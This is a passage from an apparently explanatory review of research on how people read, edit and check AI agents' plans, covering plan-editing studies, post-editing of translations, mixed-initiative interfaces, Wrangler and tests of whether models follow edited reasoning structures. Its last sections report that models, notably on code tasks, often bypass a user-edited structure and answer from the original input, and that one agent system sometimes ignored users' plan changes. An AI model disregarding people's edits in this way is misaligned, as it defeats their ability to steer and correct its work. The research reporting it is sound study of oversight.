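| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | Better |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | No significant difference |
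| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | Worse |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | Worse |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | Worse |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | Worse |

The last three rows exaggerate the damage, because a plan that already has the top score can only stay the same or go down, so a few careless edits can lower the average. But some of the damage was real. With the original plan for the alarms, the agent got the right result 95 per cent of the time when it ran alone and 89 per cent when people supervised it. With the edited plans, these figures fell to 75 and 82 per cent. The table may still understate the harm, because the researchers excluded four participants who produced more than three low-quality plans each.

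The currency task shows why a flaw can be hard to see. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction, and nobody who had to use the original plan got the right result. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had explained the rule, but only 10 to 13 per cent of them ended with the right result. The step made sense in English, and nothing in its wording showed that the agent would carry out only part of it.

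Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit, 79 to 97 per cent trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and group, and 81 to 97 per cent trusted the sound ones. Trust therefore had little to do with whether the plan was sound. He and colleagues had expected editing to help, because it resembles debugging and should make people think critically. Editing made a significant difference only for the alarms, where people who could edit judged their plans less accurately. They also found the work more demanding and frustrating and had less confidence in their plans. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple had clearly needed another look.

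People did better, at least on the trip to Japan, when they could supervise the agent's actions. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent often carried it out by choosing an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. It got the right result in 3 to 6 per cent of cases when it ran alone and 22 to 23 per cent when participants checked each action. A specific itinerary is closer to what the traveller cares about than a plan step such as "choose an itinerary", so the gulf of evaluation is narrower. Even so, more than three quarters of the people who saw the wrong itinerary did not correct it. He et al. suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan.

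### Editing the plan while the work goes on

If people judge results better than plans, it makes sense to let them see some results before settling the rest of the plan. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a document editor that lets scientific researchers do this. The user highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent suggests several plans for investigating it. The chosen plan becomes a list in the document, which the user can edit like any other list.

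Each step in Cocoa has a switch that assigns it to the agent or to the user. A researcher might have the agent search for papers but combine the findings themselves. The agent can run the plan and pause only at the user's steps, or stop after every step. The user can open the result of a step, remove irrelevant papers, add missing ones, and let the agent continue from the corrected list. They can also reword an earlier step and run it again.

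Cocoa is also designed to handle hidden dependencies. When an edit makes the later steps incoherent, the software removes them and writes new ones, which might fix step 5 of the conference plan. But some participants wanted to keep the old steps because their results were still useful.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat that used the same agent, built on GPT-4o. Sixteen researchers, mostly PhD students, spent about 25 minutes with each in late 2024, working on open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, and nobody rated it lower. The two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use or in a combined rating of how useful the results were, which had a median of 3.5 for both.

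This is better support for the idea that editing is an easy way for people to say what they want. One participant said that when a chat goes wrong, "there's not really an easy way to fix it" because there are no concrete steps to return to. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, about a third, and added 12 more. They knew their subjects well, and they could see what a step had produced before deciding what should come next. Both were less true in the Excel study, though the results aren't directly comparable because this one is a share of steps and the Excel result is a share of people (two of 24).

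It is harder to say whether participants checked the work better. They spent 34 per cent of the session looking over output in Cocoa and 54 per cent in the chat. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a move from passive reading to active steering, and participants did spend more of their time correcting the agent's results in Cocoa (15 per cent, against 3 per cent in the chat). But less time looking over output could also mean that they checked less, or that Cocoa's short lists of papers are quicker to read than a long chat answer. The researchers didn't count mistakes, so any of these explanations could be right.

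Seven of the 16 participants then used Cocoa for a week in their own research. In the lab, most had given nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely, developing arguments and deciding what was new in an idea. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and they didn't trust the agent with that. Short studies may therefore underestimate how much people take over once they know a tool and care about the result. But people who volunteer for another week with a system probably liked it already.

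### What happened when translators corrected machine drafts

Translators have been correcting machine drafts for much longer. They call it post-editing, and the industry was holding conferences about it by 1981. For years, studies disagreed about whether it saved time or harmed quality, and many translators disliked it.

*The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) reports an experiment with 16 professional translators for each of Arabic, French and German. Each person translated 27 English sentences, some from scratch and some from a Google Translate draft that they could change or delete. Editing a draft was faster on average in all three languages, and online raters who compared the translations in pairs judged the edited ones to be better. The benefit varied between people, and six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without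 a draft.

Translators who started from scratch read the sentence, typed a version and then revised it. When they had a draft, these phases blended, and they typed less and paused for longer. Green and colleagues describe this as more passive, although the translators may have been thinking during the long pauses. The draft also primed them, so their final versions were closer to the machine's wording than versions written without it. This suggests that a draft can influence the final version even when the editor is an expert who is free to discard it. Quality was also higher with the draft, so staying close to one isn't always harmful.

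The translators' opinions of the drafts were not always reliable. One translator, who didn't know that the suggestions came from Google, told the researchers they were "far better than the ones of Google".

By 2021, neural networks had replaced the older translation systems and wrote much more fluently. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had 15 professionals translate English texts into Czech, using drafts from 13 systems. Some passages came with a human translation instead, and others with no draft. Translators changed fewer words when the draft came from a better system, but they weren't reliably faster. The study rated systems by BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's text matches a human translation. Each additional point was associated with 0.04 seconds more work per word across all 13 systems, but half a second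 less among the best eight. Zouhar and colleagues warn against treating either figure as a rule. Working without a draft took 6.0 seconds per word, which was not significantly slower than post-editing.

A good draft saves typing, but the translator still has to read it and compare it with the original. This would explain why editing time didn't fall as much as the number of changes did, as the gulf of evaluation would lead us to expect. A system that translated whole documents instead of single sentences produced drafts that were among the slowest to edit, at 8.0 seconds per word. When other professionals reviewed the edited translations, those from this system had the least serious errors. The extra editing time may have improved them, but one system is not enough evidence to conclude that.

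The review also shows that the number of edits is a poor measure of how carefully someone has read. Zouhar and colleagues gave the reviewers some unedited output from the same document-level system. On a scale where 1 means identical, the reviewers' final text had a similarity of 0.92 to this raw draft, while the first group's edited versions had a similarity of 0.80. The reviewers did notice the errors in the raw draft, and rated them as far more serious than average. They made fewer changes because they had instructions to correct only true errors and leave matters of taste alone.

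Translators have two advantages over someone reading an agent's plan. They can check the draft against a fixed original text, while the conference organiser has only a rough picture of a good conference and may not know what they want until they see it. A translator's corrections also become part of the finished product without a model having to interpret them. Post-editing therefore fits the theory of direct manipulation well, and its successes may not carry over to plans.

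### Two explanations for rare editing

People who leave a plan unchanged may have read it and found it good enough, or they may not have examined it. The first explanation fits much of the Excel study, where the agent had already asked about most of what people cared about, people made fewer corrections afterwards, and almost all of them were satisfied. The first explanation also fits the translators, who changed good drafts less. Leaving a good plan alone can be the right decision, since people in the experiment by He and colleagues made good plans worse by editing them.

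The same experiment is the main evidence for the second explanation. Editing raised the score of only one of the three flawed plans, by less than half a point, and lowered the scores of all the sound ones. If people had examined the plans and edited only where necessary, their edits should have raised the scores of the flawed plans without lowering those of the sound ones. Schröppel's readers missed many of the mistakes in solutions laid out for checking, which also supports this explanation.

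*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) offers weaker evidence on a much larger scale. It covers 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in January 2026. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an app. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1).

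Users who received artifacts questioned the model less than other users did. This is surprising because they also refined their work more, and people who refined their work over several turns were generally much more likely to question the model. Anthropic suggests that polished results may look finished, that accuracy may matter less for something like a page design, or that people may test their code and show their drafts to colleagues outside the chat. This is only a correlation, and most of these artifacts were probably final products rather than plans, so the result is at best evidence of how people treat finished-looking work from a model.

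Both explanations could be true of the same person. Someone may glance at a plan and approve it because it looks sensible. With a good model, this will usually be the right decision, and they will learn from experience to keep doing it. But they would have approved a bad plan just as quickly. If so, better models will make mistakes rarer but also make people less likely to catch the ones that remain. An unedited plan is then poor evidence that anyone found it sound. Researchers could test this directly by putting a known mistake in half of the plans that people get from a current model, recording whether they read the relevant step, and checking whether they edit those plans more often than the others.

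Some people also prefer to check later. Seven participants in the Excel study liked Act Mode because it made refining the spreadsheet itself quicker or easier, and one Cocoa user let the agent run ahead because they could always go back. Checking later can save time. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read carefully, and one plan in ten contains a mistake that the reader would catch and that would take ten minutes to repair afterwards. Careful reading then takes two minutes per plan and saves one on average. The calculation changes when the result is hard to undo, for example when an agent has paid a deposit that the venue may keep.

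## Systems in which the person and the software act in one notation

Whether a plan is worth checking carefully depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. In the 1990s, HCI researchers worked out how software could make a similar calculation before acting on a guess about what the user wants. Some of them also looked for ways to make bad guesses easy to correct, and the most successful way was to have the person and the software work in one formal notation.

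### When software should act, ask or wait

When Eric Horvitz published *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), some researchers wanted to build agents that would act for the user, while others thought that better tools for direct manipulation would help more. Horvitz argued for combining the two. Most of his twelve principles address the software's frequent uncertainty about what the user wants. The software should weigh the likely benefits and harms before acting, ask when the answer would settle something important, and do less when the uncertainty is greater. The user should be able to start or stop it easily, dismiss a bad guess easily, and refine an imperfect result. The remaining principles concern timing, courtesy, memory of recent interactions, learning from the user, and offering help that is worth having.

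Horvitz's example is LookOut, an assistant for the email program Outlook. When the user opens a message, a classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages estimates the probability that the user will want to schedule something. LookOut can then open the calendar and fill in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it can't identify the day the message refers to, it shows the most likely week instead of filling in a time.

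LookOut can act or not act, and the user either wants to schedule something or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The figures here are invented.

| | User has the goal | User doesn't have the goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software acts | 1 | 0 |
| Software doesn't act | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Doing nothing when the user wants an appointment still scores 0.4, because the user can make one by hand. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

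- Acting: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- Not acting: 0.4 × *p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

The two are equal when *p* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6. Above this threshold the software should act, and below it the software should leave the user alone. The general formula, writing A for acting, G for the goal and ¬ for "not", is:

*p\** = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

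The first bracket is the harm done by an unwanted action (0.9 here), and the last is the benefit of a wanted one (0.6). The threshold is therefore the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit, or 0.9 / 1.5.

The threshold changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that a user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help. If the utility of that outcome drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the benefit of acting rises to 0.9 and the threshold falls to 0.5. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window bothers the user less. If its utility rises from 0 to 0.5, with the other original figures unchanged, the threshold falls to 0.4. A user who is concentrating hard on something else minds the interruption more, which raises the threshold.

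The software can also ask first. Suppose that asking has a utility of 0.8 if the user has the goal, because answering takes a moment, and 0.7 if not, because a needless question is less annoying than a needless action. The expected utility of asking is then 0.7 + 0.1*p*. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 0.33, asking is best between about 0.33 and 0.78, and acting is best above that. At 0.6, the threshold without the option to ask, acting and not acting each have an expected utility of 0.6, while asking has 0.76. LookOut uses two thresholds of this kind, and users can set them directly.

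Suppose the conference agent has to decide whether the user who cut the budget also wants the bookings trimmed. If it only rewrites step 5 of the plan, the user can easily change it back, so a wrong guess does little harm and the threshold for acting is low. Before paying a nonrefundable deposit, the agent should probably ask even when it is fairly sure. Asking may also bother users less than designers fear, since people in the Excel study answered most of the agent's questions.

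Horvitz's calculation is much harder to carry out for the conference agent than for LookOut. LookOut considered one goal, and its developers had trained a classifier to estimate the probability of that goal. The user who typed 15,000 may want a cheaper venue or fewer speakers, may have found another source of money for travel, or may have mistyped. Each possibility would need its own probability and utilities. The calculation is therefore a better guide to what an agent should consider than to exactly when it should act.

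### A shared language for cleaning data

LookOut's guesses were easy to correct because they were ordinary appointments, with the same fields the user would have filled in by hand. In *Agency + Automation*, Jeffrey Heer (2018) generalized this into a strategy he called shared representations. In notes on Heer's 2019 paper, the researcher Andy Matuschak describes them as representations of actions that either a person or a machine can create, that the person can easily adapt, and that the machine can interpret. Heer's first example is search suggestions. The user and the software both write search terms in the same box, so the user can accept a suggestion, change it or keep typing.

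In most work, the person's actions resemble the result they want less closely. Someone cleaning a messy table selects cells and words, but needs a set of instructions that will tidy thousands of rows. Heer's solution is a domain-specific language, meaning a small programming language for one kind of task. *Wrangler* (Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues, 2011) has such a language for data cleaning, with eight classes of operation and a visual interface on top.

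In the worked example, an analyst has a file of crime figures for American states. Each state's name appears only in a heading such as "Reported crime in Alaska", and the analyst wants the names in their own column.

1. The analyst selects the word "Alaska" in the table.
2. Wrangler proposes several operations, including one that extracts the characters between positions 18 and 24. This would turn "Arizona" into "Arizon". The analyst selects "Arizona" as well, and Wrangler now proposes extracting whatever comes after "in".
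3. Wrangler highlights the text it would extract and shows the new column before anything changes.
4. The analyst can edit the proposal. It appears as a short English description, and clicking on a part of it, such as the name of the column, opens a small editor for that part.
5. The analyst accepts, and a program carries out the operation on the whole table and adds it to a script.

The analyst then names the column "State", fills its empty cells by copying each name downwards, removes the headings and rearranges the table by year. The finished script has nine statements. Other people can read it, change it or run it on next year's file.

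Twelve people who work with data did three short tasks in both Wrangler and Excel. For every task, the typical time in Wrangler was at most half the time in Excel, although the difference was not statistically significant for the third, rearranging a table. The datasets had no more than 30 rows, so people could have done everything by hand, and larger datasets would probably have favoured Wrangler more. Heer reports that people liked suggestions that responded to what they had just done but often ignored unprompted ones, because they preferred to keep the initiative. Horvitz's calculation allows for this if the utilities are right, but designers could easily overestimate how much people want unrequested help.

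The language had to be readable as well as precise. *Predictive Interaction for Data Transformation* (Heer, Hellerstein and Kandel, 2015) describes a later commercial version made by Trifacta, where all three worked. It originally displayed its suggestions as regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. Even experienced programmers found it hard to choose between the suggestions quickly and accurately, so the designers replaced the expressions with a language built from clauses such as "before" and "after". They also kept the language small, so that the software has fewer possibilities to search when it guesses what the user wants, and the user has fewer to tell apart.

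Heer applies the same idea to charts. In Voyager, a tool for exploring data, the user's charts and the software's suggestions are both specifications in a language called Vega-Lite. People saw more than four times as many combinations of variables as with existing tools, though one worried about starting to "think less" as a result. Heer's third case, translation, differs because the shared representation is ordinary text and the corrected text is itself the product, as in the post-editing experiment that Heer helped run.

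### One formal plan for a person and an agent

A Wrangler script describes what to do to a table but not who will do it or why. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) developed a theory of the plans people make together, which they call SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan are cooking dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make the lasagna, and they will make dessert together.

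For this to be a SharedPlan, Kate and Dan must agree on at least part of a recipe, meaning a set of steps that will produce the dinner, and each must know that the other agrees. Each must intend that the dinner gets made and that the other succeeds with their share. They also need a plan for each step, held by one or both of them. Kate doesn't have to know how Dan makes lasagna, but they have to notice if both will need the same pan at once. The plan can be incomplete at any stage, as long as they keep filling it in. It consists of beliefs and intentions, so a document could record it but wouldn't be the plan itself.

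Grosz and Kraus wrote their theory in formal logic as a specification for agent designers, not for a computer to run directly. Rich, Sidner and Lesh (2000) implemented part of it in *COLLAGEN*, replacing one of the two people with a software agent. A developer gives Collagen a library of recipes. The recipe for recording a television programme is to display the schedule, add the programme and, if necessary, report a conflict. It also fixes the order of these steps and requires the programme the agent adds to be the one the user asked for.

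Collagen records the joint plan as a tree of goals and steps. Whenever either party does or says something, Collagen works out how that contributes to the current goal and updates the tree. An action or remark may complete a step, settle who will do one, or supply a missing detail. When the user does something without explaining it, Collagen looks for ways to extend the plan to include that action. If there is exactly one, Collagen adds it to the tree. If there are several, it waits for the next action or asks the user. In one demonstration, a user came back from lunch and asked, "Where are we?", and the agent named the current step and the larger task it belonged to.

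Some of the agents built with Collagen understood speech, but others offered the user a menu of things to say that fitted the current state of the plan. The menu avoided misunderstanding by including only sentences that the software could handle.

Rich and Sidner point out that researchers had validated the SharedPlans theory on a range of human tasks. That is good evidence about how people collaborate, but a Collagen agent has beliefs and intentions only as entries in a data structure. The theory could apply to such an agent because developers had limited the collaboration to goals and steps in the recipe library. A language model has no such limit on what it can discuss, so we can't infer from Collagen's success whether a plan in plain English would work as well.

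### Why an edit has a reliable effect

Suppose the analyst changes one word in the finished Wrangler script, so that empty cells in the "State" column copy the name below them instead of the one above. Wrangler runs the script again and labels Alabama's figures "Alaska". The edit was a mistake, but its effect follows exactly from the rules of the language and would be the same every time.

This works because different parts of the software make the suggestions and carry out the script. To make suggestions, Wrangler uses hand-written rules and statistics about which operations are common in earlier scripts. It may rank the operation that the analyst wants far down the list or not suggest it at all. But once a statement is in the script, it is run by an interpreter, a program that follows fixed rules and doesn't use the statistics. The suggestions can therefore be quite poor without making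 the analyst's edits any less reliable.

As with a spreadsheet, the person and the software act on the script in the same way but read it differently. The interpreter also catches some hidden dependencies. If the analyst turns off the step that names the "State" column, the next step has no "State" column to fill, and Wrangler marks the broken step in red. But copying names from below is a valid operation, so it produces no warning. An interpreter can find steps that it cannot run, but the person has to notice when a step runs and does the wrong thing.

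The preview partly helps with this. Participants with little programming experience relied almost entirely on previews, and one said, "I just look at the picture." Kandel and colleagues note that two operations may look the same in a preview but behave differently on new data. If all the states in the file had six letters, extracting positions 18 to 24 would look right, and the analyst would discover the problem only when new data included "Arizona".

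### Current tools that combine an interpreter and a language model

Many recent tools combine a language model with a structured document that looks like executable notation. Whether an edit has a guaranteed effect depends on what reads the document next.

*ViviDoc* (Tang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that produces interactive teaching pages. The user enters a topic, and a language model writes a specification that divides the topic into units. Each unit describes what the text should explain and specifies the interaction in four parts: the variables, what appears on screen, what the reader can change, and the fact the reader should discover. In a unit about π, the reader can drag a slider to set a circle's radius between 0.5 and 5. The page recalculates the circumference and diameter, and the reader should discover that their ratio is always about 3.14.

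The user can edit the specification before the system makes the page. *Demonstrating ViviDoc* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls such edits "targeted and predictable" and gives the example of changing a slider's range. This reasonably describes what usually happens, because a labelled range leaves a model much less to interpret than a paragraph would. But a language model, rather than an interpreter, turns the specification into a page. The model reads it once to write the text and again to write the code for the interactive part. If the user changes the upper limit to 10, the model will probably write a slider that goes up to 10. If it writes one that stops at 5, the page will still pass the check for valid HTML (the language of web pages). A reader who drags the slider gets a fixed result because the finished page is a program, but the teacher who edited the specification had no guarantee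 that the page would match the edit.

Tang and colleagues say that the fact to be discovered gives their evaluator an objective criterion for correctness. This is a good idea, since a program could try several radii and check the ratio. But the checks they describe cover only whether the text is coherent, every unit is present and the HTML is valid.

Three experts preferred ViviDoc's pages to pages that the same model wrote in a single step, rating the quality of the interaction 4.00 and 2.40 out of 5 on average. This comparison left out human editing, and ViviDoc called the model several times while the alternative called it once, so the specification may not account for the whole difference. In a separate study, three users rated how intuitive it was to edit the specification, giving it an average of 4.33 out of 5. Neither result shows how often an edit appears correctly in the page.

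*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, Bond and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that connects phrases in an article to the data behind them. When an author selects a phrase such as "better than", a language model writes an expression in Fluid, a programming language that tracks which data each result came from. Fluid runs the expression and checks that it produces the original phrase. If it doesn't, the tool returns the error to the model for another attempt. The author can then point at the phrase in a draft of the web page, see which figures it depends on, and approve or reject the link.

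After that, the phrase is the output of a program. If someone corrects the data, Fluid recalculates the wording without a language model, and "does not further improve" may become "further improves". In the conference plan, the description of the bookings could change from "within" to "over" the budget as soon as the user typed 15,000.

| | What a language model does | What a program does |
|---|---|---|
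| ViviDoc | Writes the specification; rereads it to write the page's text and code | Enforces the specification's structure; checks the HTML; runs the finished page |
| Data-linked authoring | Finds suitable phrases; writes an expression for each | Runs the expression; compares the result with the phrase; traces the data |

A program can run reliably and still compute the wrong thing. Piscitelli and colleagues' tool, which used the 2024 model GPT-4o, wrote a correct expression in 75 per cent of cases when it was given the value the expression should produce, and in 57 per cent when it wasn't. It succeeded in 97 per cent of cases that involved finding a minimum or maximum, but in none that involved ranking. A newer model would probably do better. The researchers also changed the data to see whether the expressions still gave the right answer. In 121 of 300 test runs, at least one expression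 failed this check, though 42 of those runs still succeeded in the end. One expression looked up the training time of a system called LSTM2 instead of LSTM, an error the researchers would have missed if they had checked only the original data.

A language model can misunderstand the person in both tools, but at different times. With data-linked authoring, the model can misunderstand when it writes the expression, but the author can examine the expression before approving it, and the approved version then behaves the same way on every run. In ViviDoc, the model can misunderstand each time it rereads the specification, so one correct page is only weak evidence that the next will be correct.

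### What a fixed notation leaves out

An executable notation covers only what its designers foresaw. Wrangler users had seven of the ten fastest times for rearranging a table, but also three of the four slowest. Some people had filtered the suggestions to the wrong type of operation and kept searching among them. In Excel, people who got stuck could move the cells by hand, which Wrangler didn't allow. Heer and colleagues describe a similar "cliff" in other visual tools, where users suddenly need something the interface can't express and have to write code. Their own tool lets experts type statements in its language when the suggestions are bad, but this doesn't help people who can't program, or anyone who wants something outside the language.

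The notation may also force a vague idea into a precise form. In one of Piscitelli and colleagues' examples, the article describes one system as "significantly better" than another. Their program calculates "better" by comparing two numbers, but "significantly" remains ordinary text. If new data reduced the difference to almost nothing, the sentence would still read "significantly better". The researchers expect words like "slightly" and "usually" to be difficult because their meaning depends on the context and the reader.

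In prose, by contrast, the conference organiser can add a requirement to the plan even if no designer anticipated it, such as "choose somewhere that our oldest speaker can reach without changing trains". This requirement could affect the city, the shortlist and the travel budget. A good model may take it into account in all three, but nothing guarantees that it will do so in any of them.

Language models make a fixed notation less limiting because they can write new parts of it on request. Piscitelli and colleagues plan to have a model write missing functions when their tool needs them, so that its designers don't have to supply every one in advance. Someone still has to check that a new function for "easy to reach" measures what the organiser had in mind. Handing the last step of a task to a tool can also make a model's results match an edit more closely, as in the experiments described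 in the next section.

A document can combine both forms, with a table for the money and notes for everything else, but edits in one part may contradict the other. Wrangler lets analysts attach notes to the steps of a script, which its interpreter ignores. If the organiser keeps the budget in a spreadsheet and writes beside it that a separate grant will pay for travel, the spreadsheet will keep subtracting the 4,000 until a person or a model changes the formula.

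## Whether a model follows the document after a person edits it

Unlike a Wrangler script, a plan in English has only a language model to interpret it. Magentic-UI is an experimental Microsoft system in which people work with agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write in *Magentic-UI* that "the user-facing plan does not match the agent's internal representation", so any edit has to be translatable into the agent's own plan. Their next sentence seems to contradict this by describing the plan as a list of instructions in ordinary language that the user and the agent share. Even if the software stores only one list, the user can't see how an edit affects the model's activations.

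In Magentic-UI, a language model called the Orchestrator writes the plan. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat. The Orchestrator then writes an updated plan that takes the edits into account, and this repeats until the user accepts it. During the work, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether it needs a new plan, and it decides what message to send the next agent. Mozannar and colleagues compare the format to a small programming language that the Orchestrator interprets. The format isn't an executable notation, though, because the Orchestrator is a language model.

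They tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. Using GPT-4o, the agents answered 30.3 per cent correctly on their own and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user, which was another copy of GPT-4o that had a human-written plan for each question. Besides commenting on plans, the simulated user helped when the agents got stuck and supplied the final answer when they gave none, which happened in 18 per cent of the tasks. Those answers, rather than planning together, could account for much of the improvement.

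Twelve real users also tried Magentic-UI, having it order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium prices at the same time. Four said that it followed their plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it didn't adopt their changes. Ten changed something while the agents were working, with mixed success, and one of them complained that the system had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Mozannar and colleagues didn't count how often an edit took effect, which would have been hard because an edit to a plan in English often has no single correct result.

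### A test in which each edit implies one answer

*Breaking the Chain* avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the result from the intermediate document. In one task, the model receives a student's answer to a chemistry question and a checklist of points the answer should contain. It marks each point true or false, then gives a grade, which should equal the number of points marked true. The researchers edit the checklist but not the student's answer, and put the edited checklist into the model's context as though the model had just written it. The model then gives the grade. Each checklist has only one correct grade, so the researchers can tell whether the model followed the edit.

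Suppose *m* is the structure that the model wrote, *y* is its answer, and *C*(*m*) is the answer that the rule gives for that structure. After the edit, these become *m′*, *y′* and *C*(*m′*). For *N* cases, the two measures of faithfulness are:

- F_ID = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*C*(*m*) = *y*]
- F_Strong = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*C*(*m*) = *y* and *C*(*m′*) = *y′*]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false. F_ID ("in-distribution" faithfulness) is the share of cases in which the model's answer agrees with its own unedited structure. F_Strong is the share in which the answer agrees with the structure both before and after the edit. The researchers also report the share that agree after the edit, whether or not they agreed before it. This share most directly measures intervention faithfulness, which is how often the output changes as the edit implies it should.

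Here are three students' answers to a question about removing electrons from silicon atoms. The first two are real cases from the model Qwen3-8B, and the third is invented.

| Student | Points marked true | Model's grade | Points marked true after the edit | Model's new grade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

For the first student, the researchers changed one point from true to false, and the grade fell as it should. For the second, they replaced a mistaken checklist with the correct one. The new grade was right, but the original grade of 6 didn't match a checklist with four points marked true. The paper says it did, which seems to be a mistake. For the third, the grade matched the original checklist but didn't change after the edit.

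Two of the three grades agree with the original checklist, so F_ID is 0.67. Two also agree with the edited checklist, but only the first student's case passes both tests, so F_Strong is 0.33. The two measures differ because the third student's case passes only the first test. A teacher who looked only at that student's original checklist and grade would have thought the model was using the checklist, and would have had to edit the checklist to find out otherwise.

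### How often the answer changed with the edit

The researchers ran this test on four benchmarks with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives the results for the largest, Qwen3-235B.

| Task | What the model writes first | Example of an edit | F_ID | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grade a chemistry answer | A checklist | Change a point to false | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Check a factual claim | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | Reverse an answer | 0.45 | 0.10 |
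| Check a statement against a table | A database-style query | Change a column | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Predict the output of code | A trace of the variables, line by line | Change a value | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The gap between the two measures averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. It was only about 7 points for statements about tables, but mainly because the models' answers seldom agreed with their own queries in the first place.

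Larger models were better at following edited checklists when grading, probably because they were better at adding up the points. With code, larger models often did worse. Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model at predicting the code's output, but its faithfulness fell from 0.74 to 0.16 when the test included edits. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace shows the intermediate value 4, and the output is 8. If someone changes the 4 to 7, the trace implies an output of 14. But the function is still in the context, so a model that can work out the answer from the function doesn't need the trace.

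The models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. The difference was largest for chemistry and tables and smallest for factual claims. This is a problem for users, who normally edit a document to correct it. The researchers didn't test the cause, but they introduced mistakes into structures that the model had got right and corrected those that it had got wrong. The corrections therefore applied to inputs that were already difficult for the model, and it still had access to these inputs, which could mislead it in the same way again. A correction may also change several points at once, as it did for the second student.

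### Instructions, training and tools

The researchers tried three ways to make the models follow edits. The simplest was to add an instruction to the prompt. One version warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to give it priority over the original input. A stronger version called the structure "the ultimate truth" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

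They also trained two models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair followed the edit and the other kept to the original answer, and training made the first more likely. The table shows how both methods affected F_Strong for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Strongest prompt | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry answers | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
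| Factual claims | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Statements about tables | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Code | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Stronger prompts worked much better for some larger models. On factual claims, they raised Qwen3-32B's score for following edits from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.59 to 0.75. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 0.10 to 0.01 on the same task, but its accuracy also fell to zero, so the prompt may have disrupted its answers in some other way. On code, even the strongest prompt had no effect on Qwen3-235B. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual claims from 0.63 to 0.92 without making it any better at following edits, which a user could not tell from the accuracy alone.

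The most effective remedy was to have a tool do the last step. The researchers told the model to pass its structure to a small program, which applied the rule and returned the result. This reduced the gap to less than 3 points in most cases. The exceptions were mostly very small models that struggled to write the checklist in the form the tool required.

### Failing to compute and bypassing the document

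The gap has two plausible explanations. The model may use the edited structure but work out the result incorrectly, as someone might miscount the ticks on a checklist. Or it may ignore the structure and work out the answer from the original input.

*Breaking the Chain* favours the first explanation overall, because the gap nearly disappeared when a program did the computing. But using a program would close the gap under either explanation. The model then only has to copy the structure, so it doesn't have to calculate anything and has no chance to give an answer of its own.

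The code results fit the second explanation much better, as the researchers conclude. A model that correctly predicts the output of most of the functions should not find it hard to double a 7, and computing errors should become rarer as models improve, not more common. The results on factual claims also support this explanation. The models judged 82 per cent of the claims correctly without a checklist, so they often had another way to reach a verdict. They have no such alternative when grading chemistry answers, because a student's answer doesn't imply a particular grade until someone has gone through the points. Most of the larger models followed edits best on this task.

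Bypassing alone is a harder way to explain why the model followed corruptions more often than corrections. A model should be most confident in its own answer when it got the structure right, so it should resist corrupting edits most. Since it followed them more often, failures to compute the harder cases probably played some part. Hiding the original input after the edit could separate the two explanations. If a model then gave the right result from the structure alone, but not when it could also see the input, it would have been bypassing the structure.

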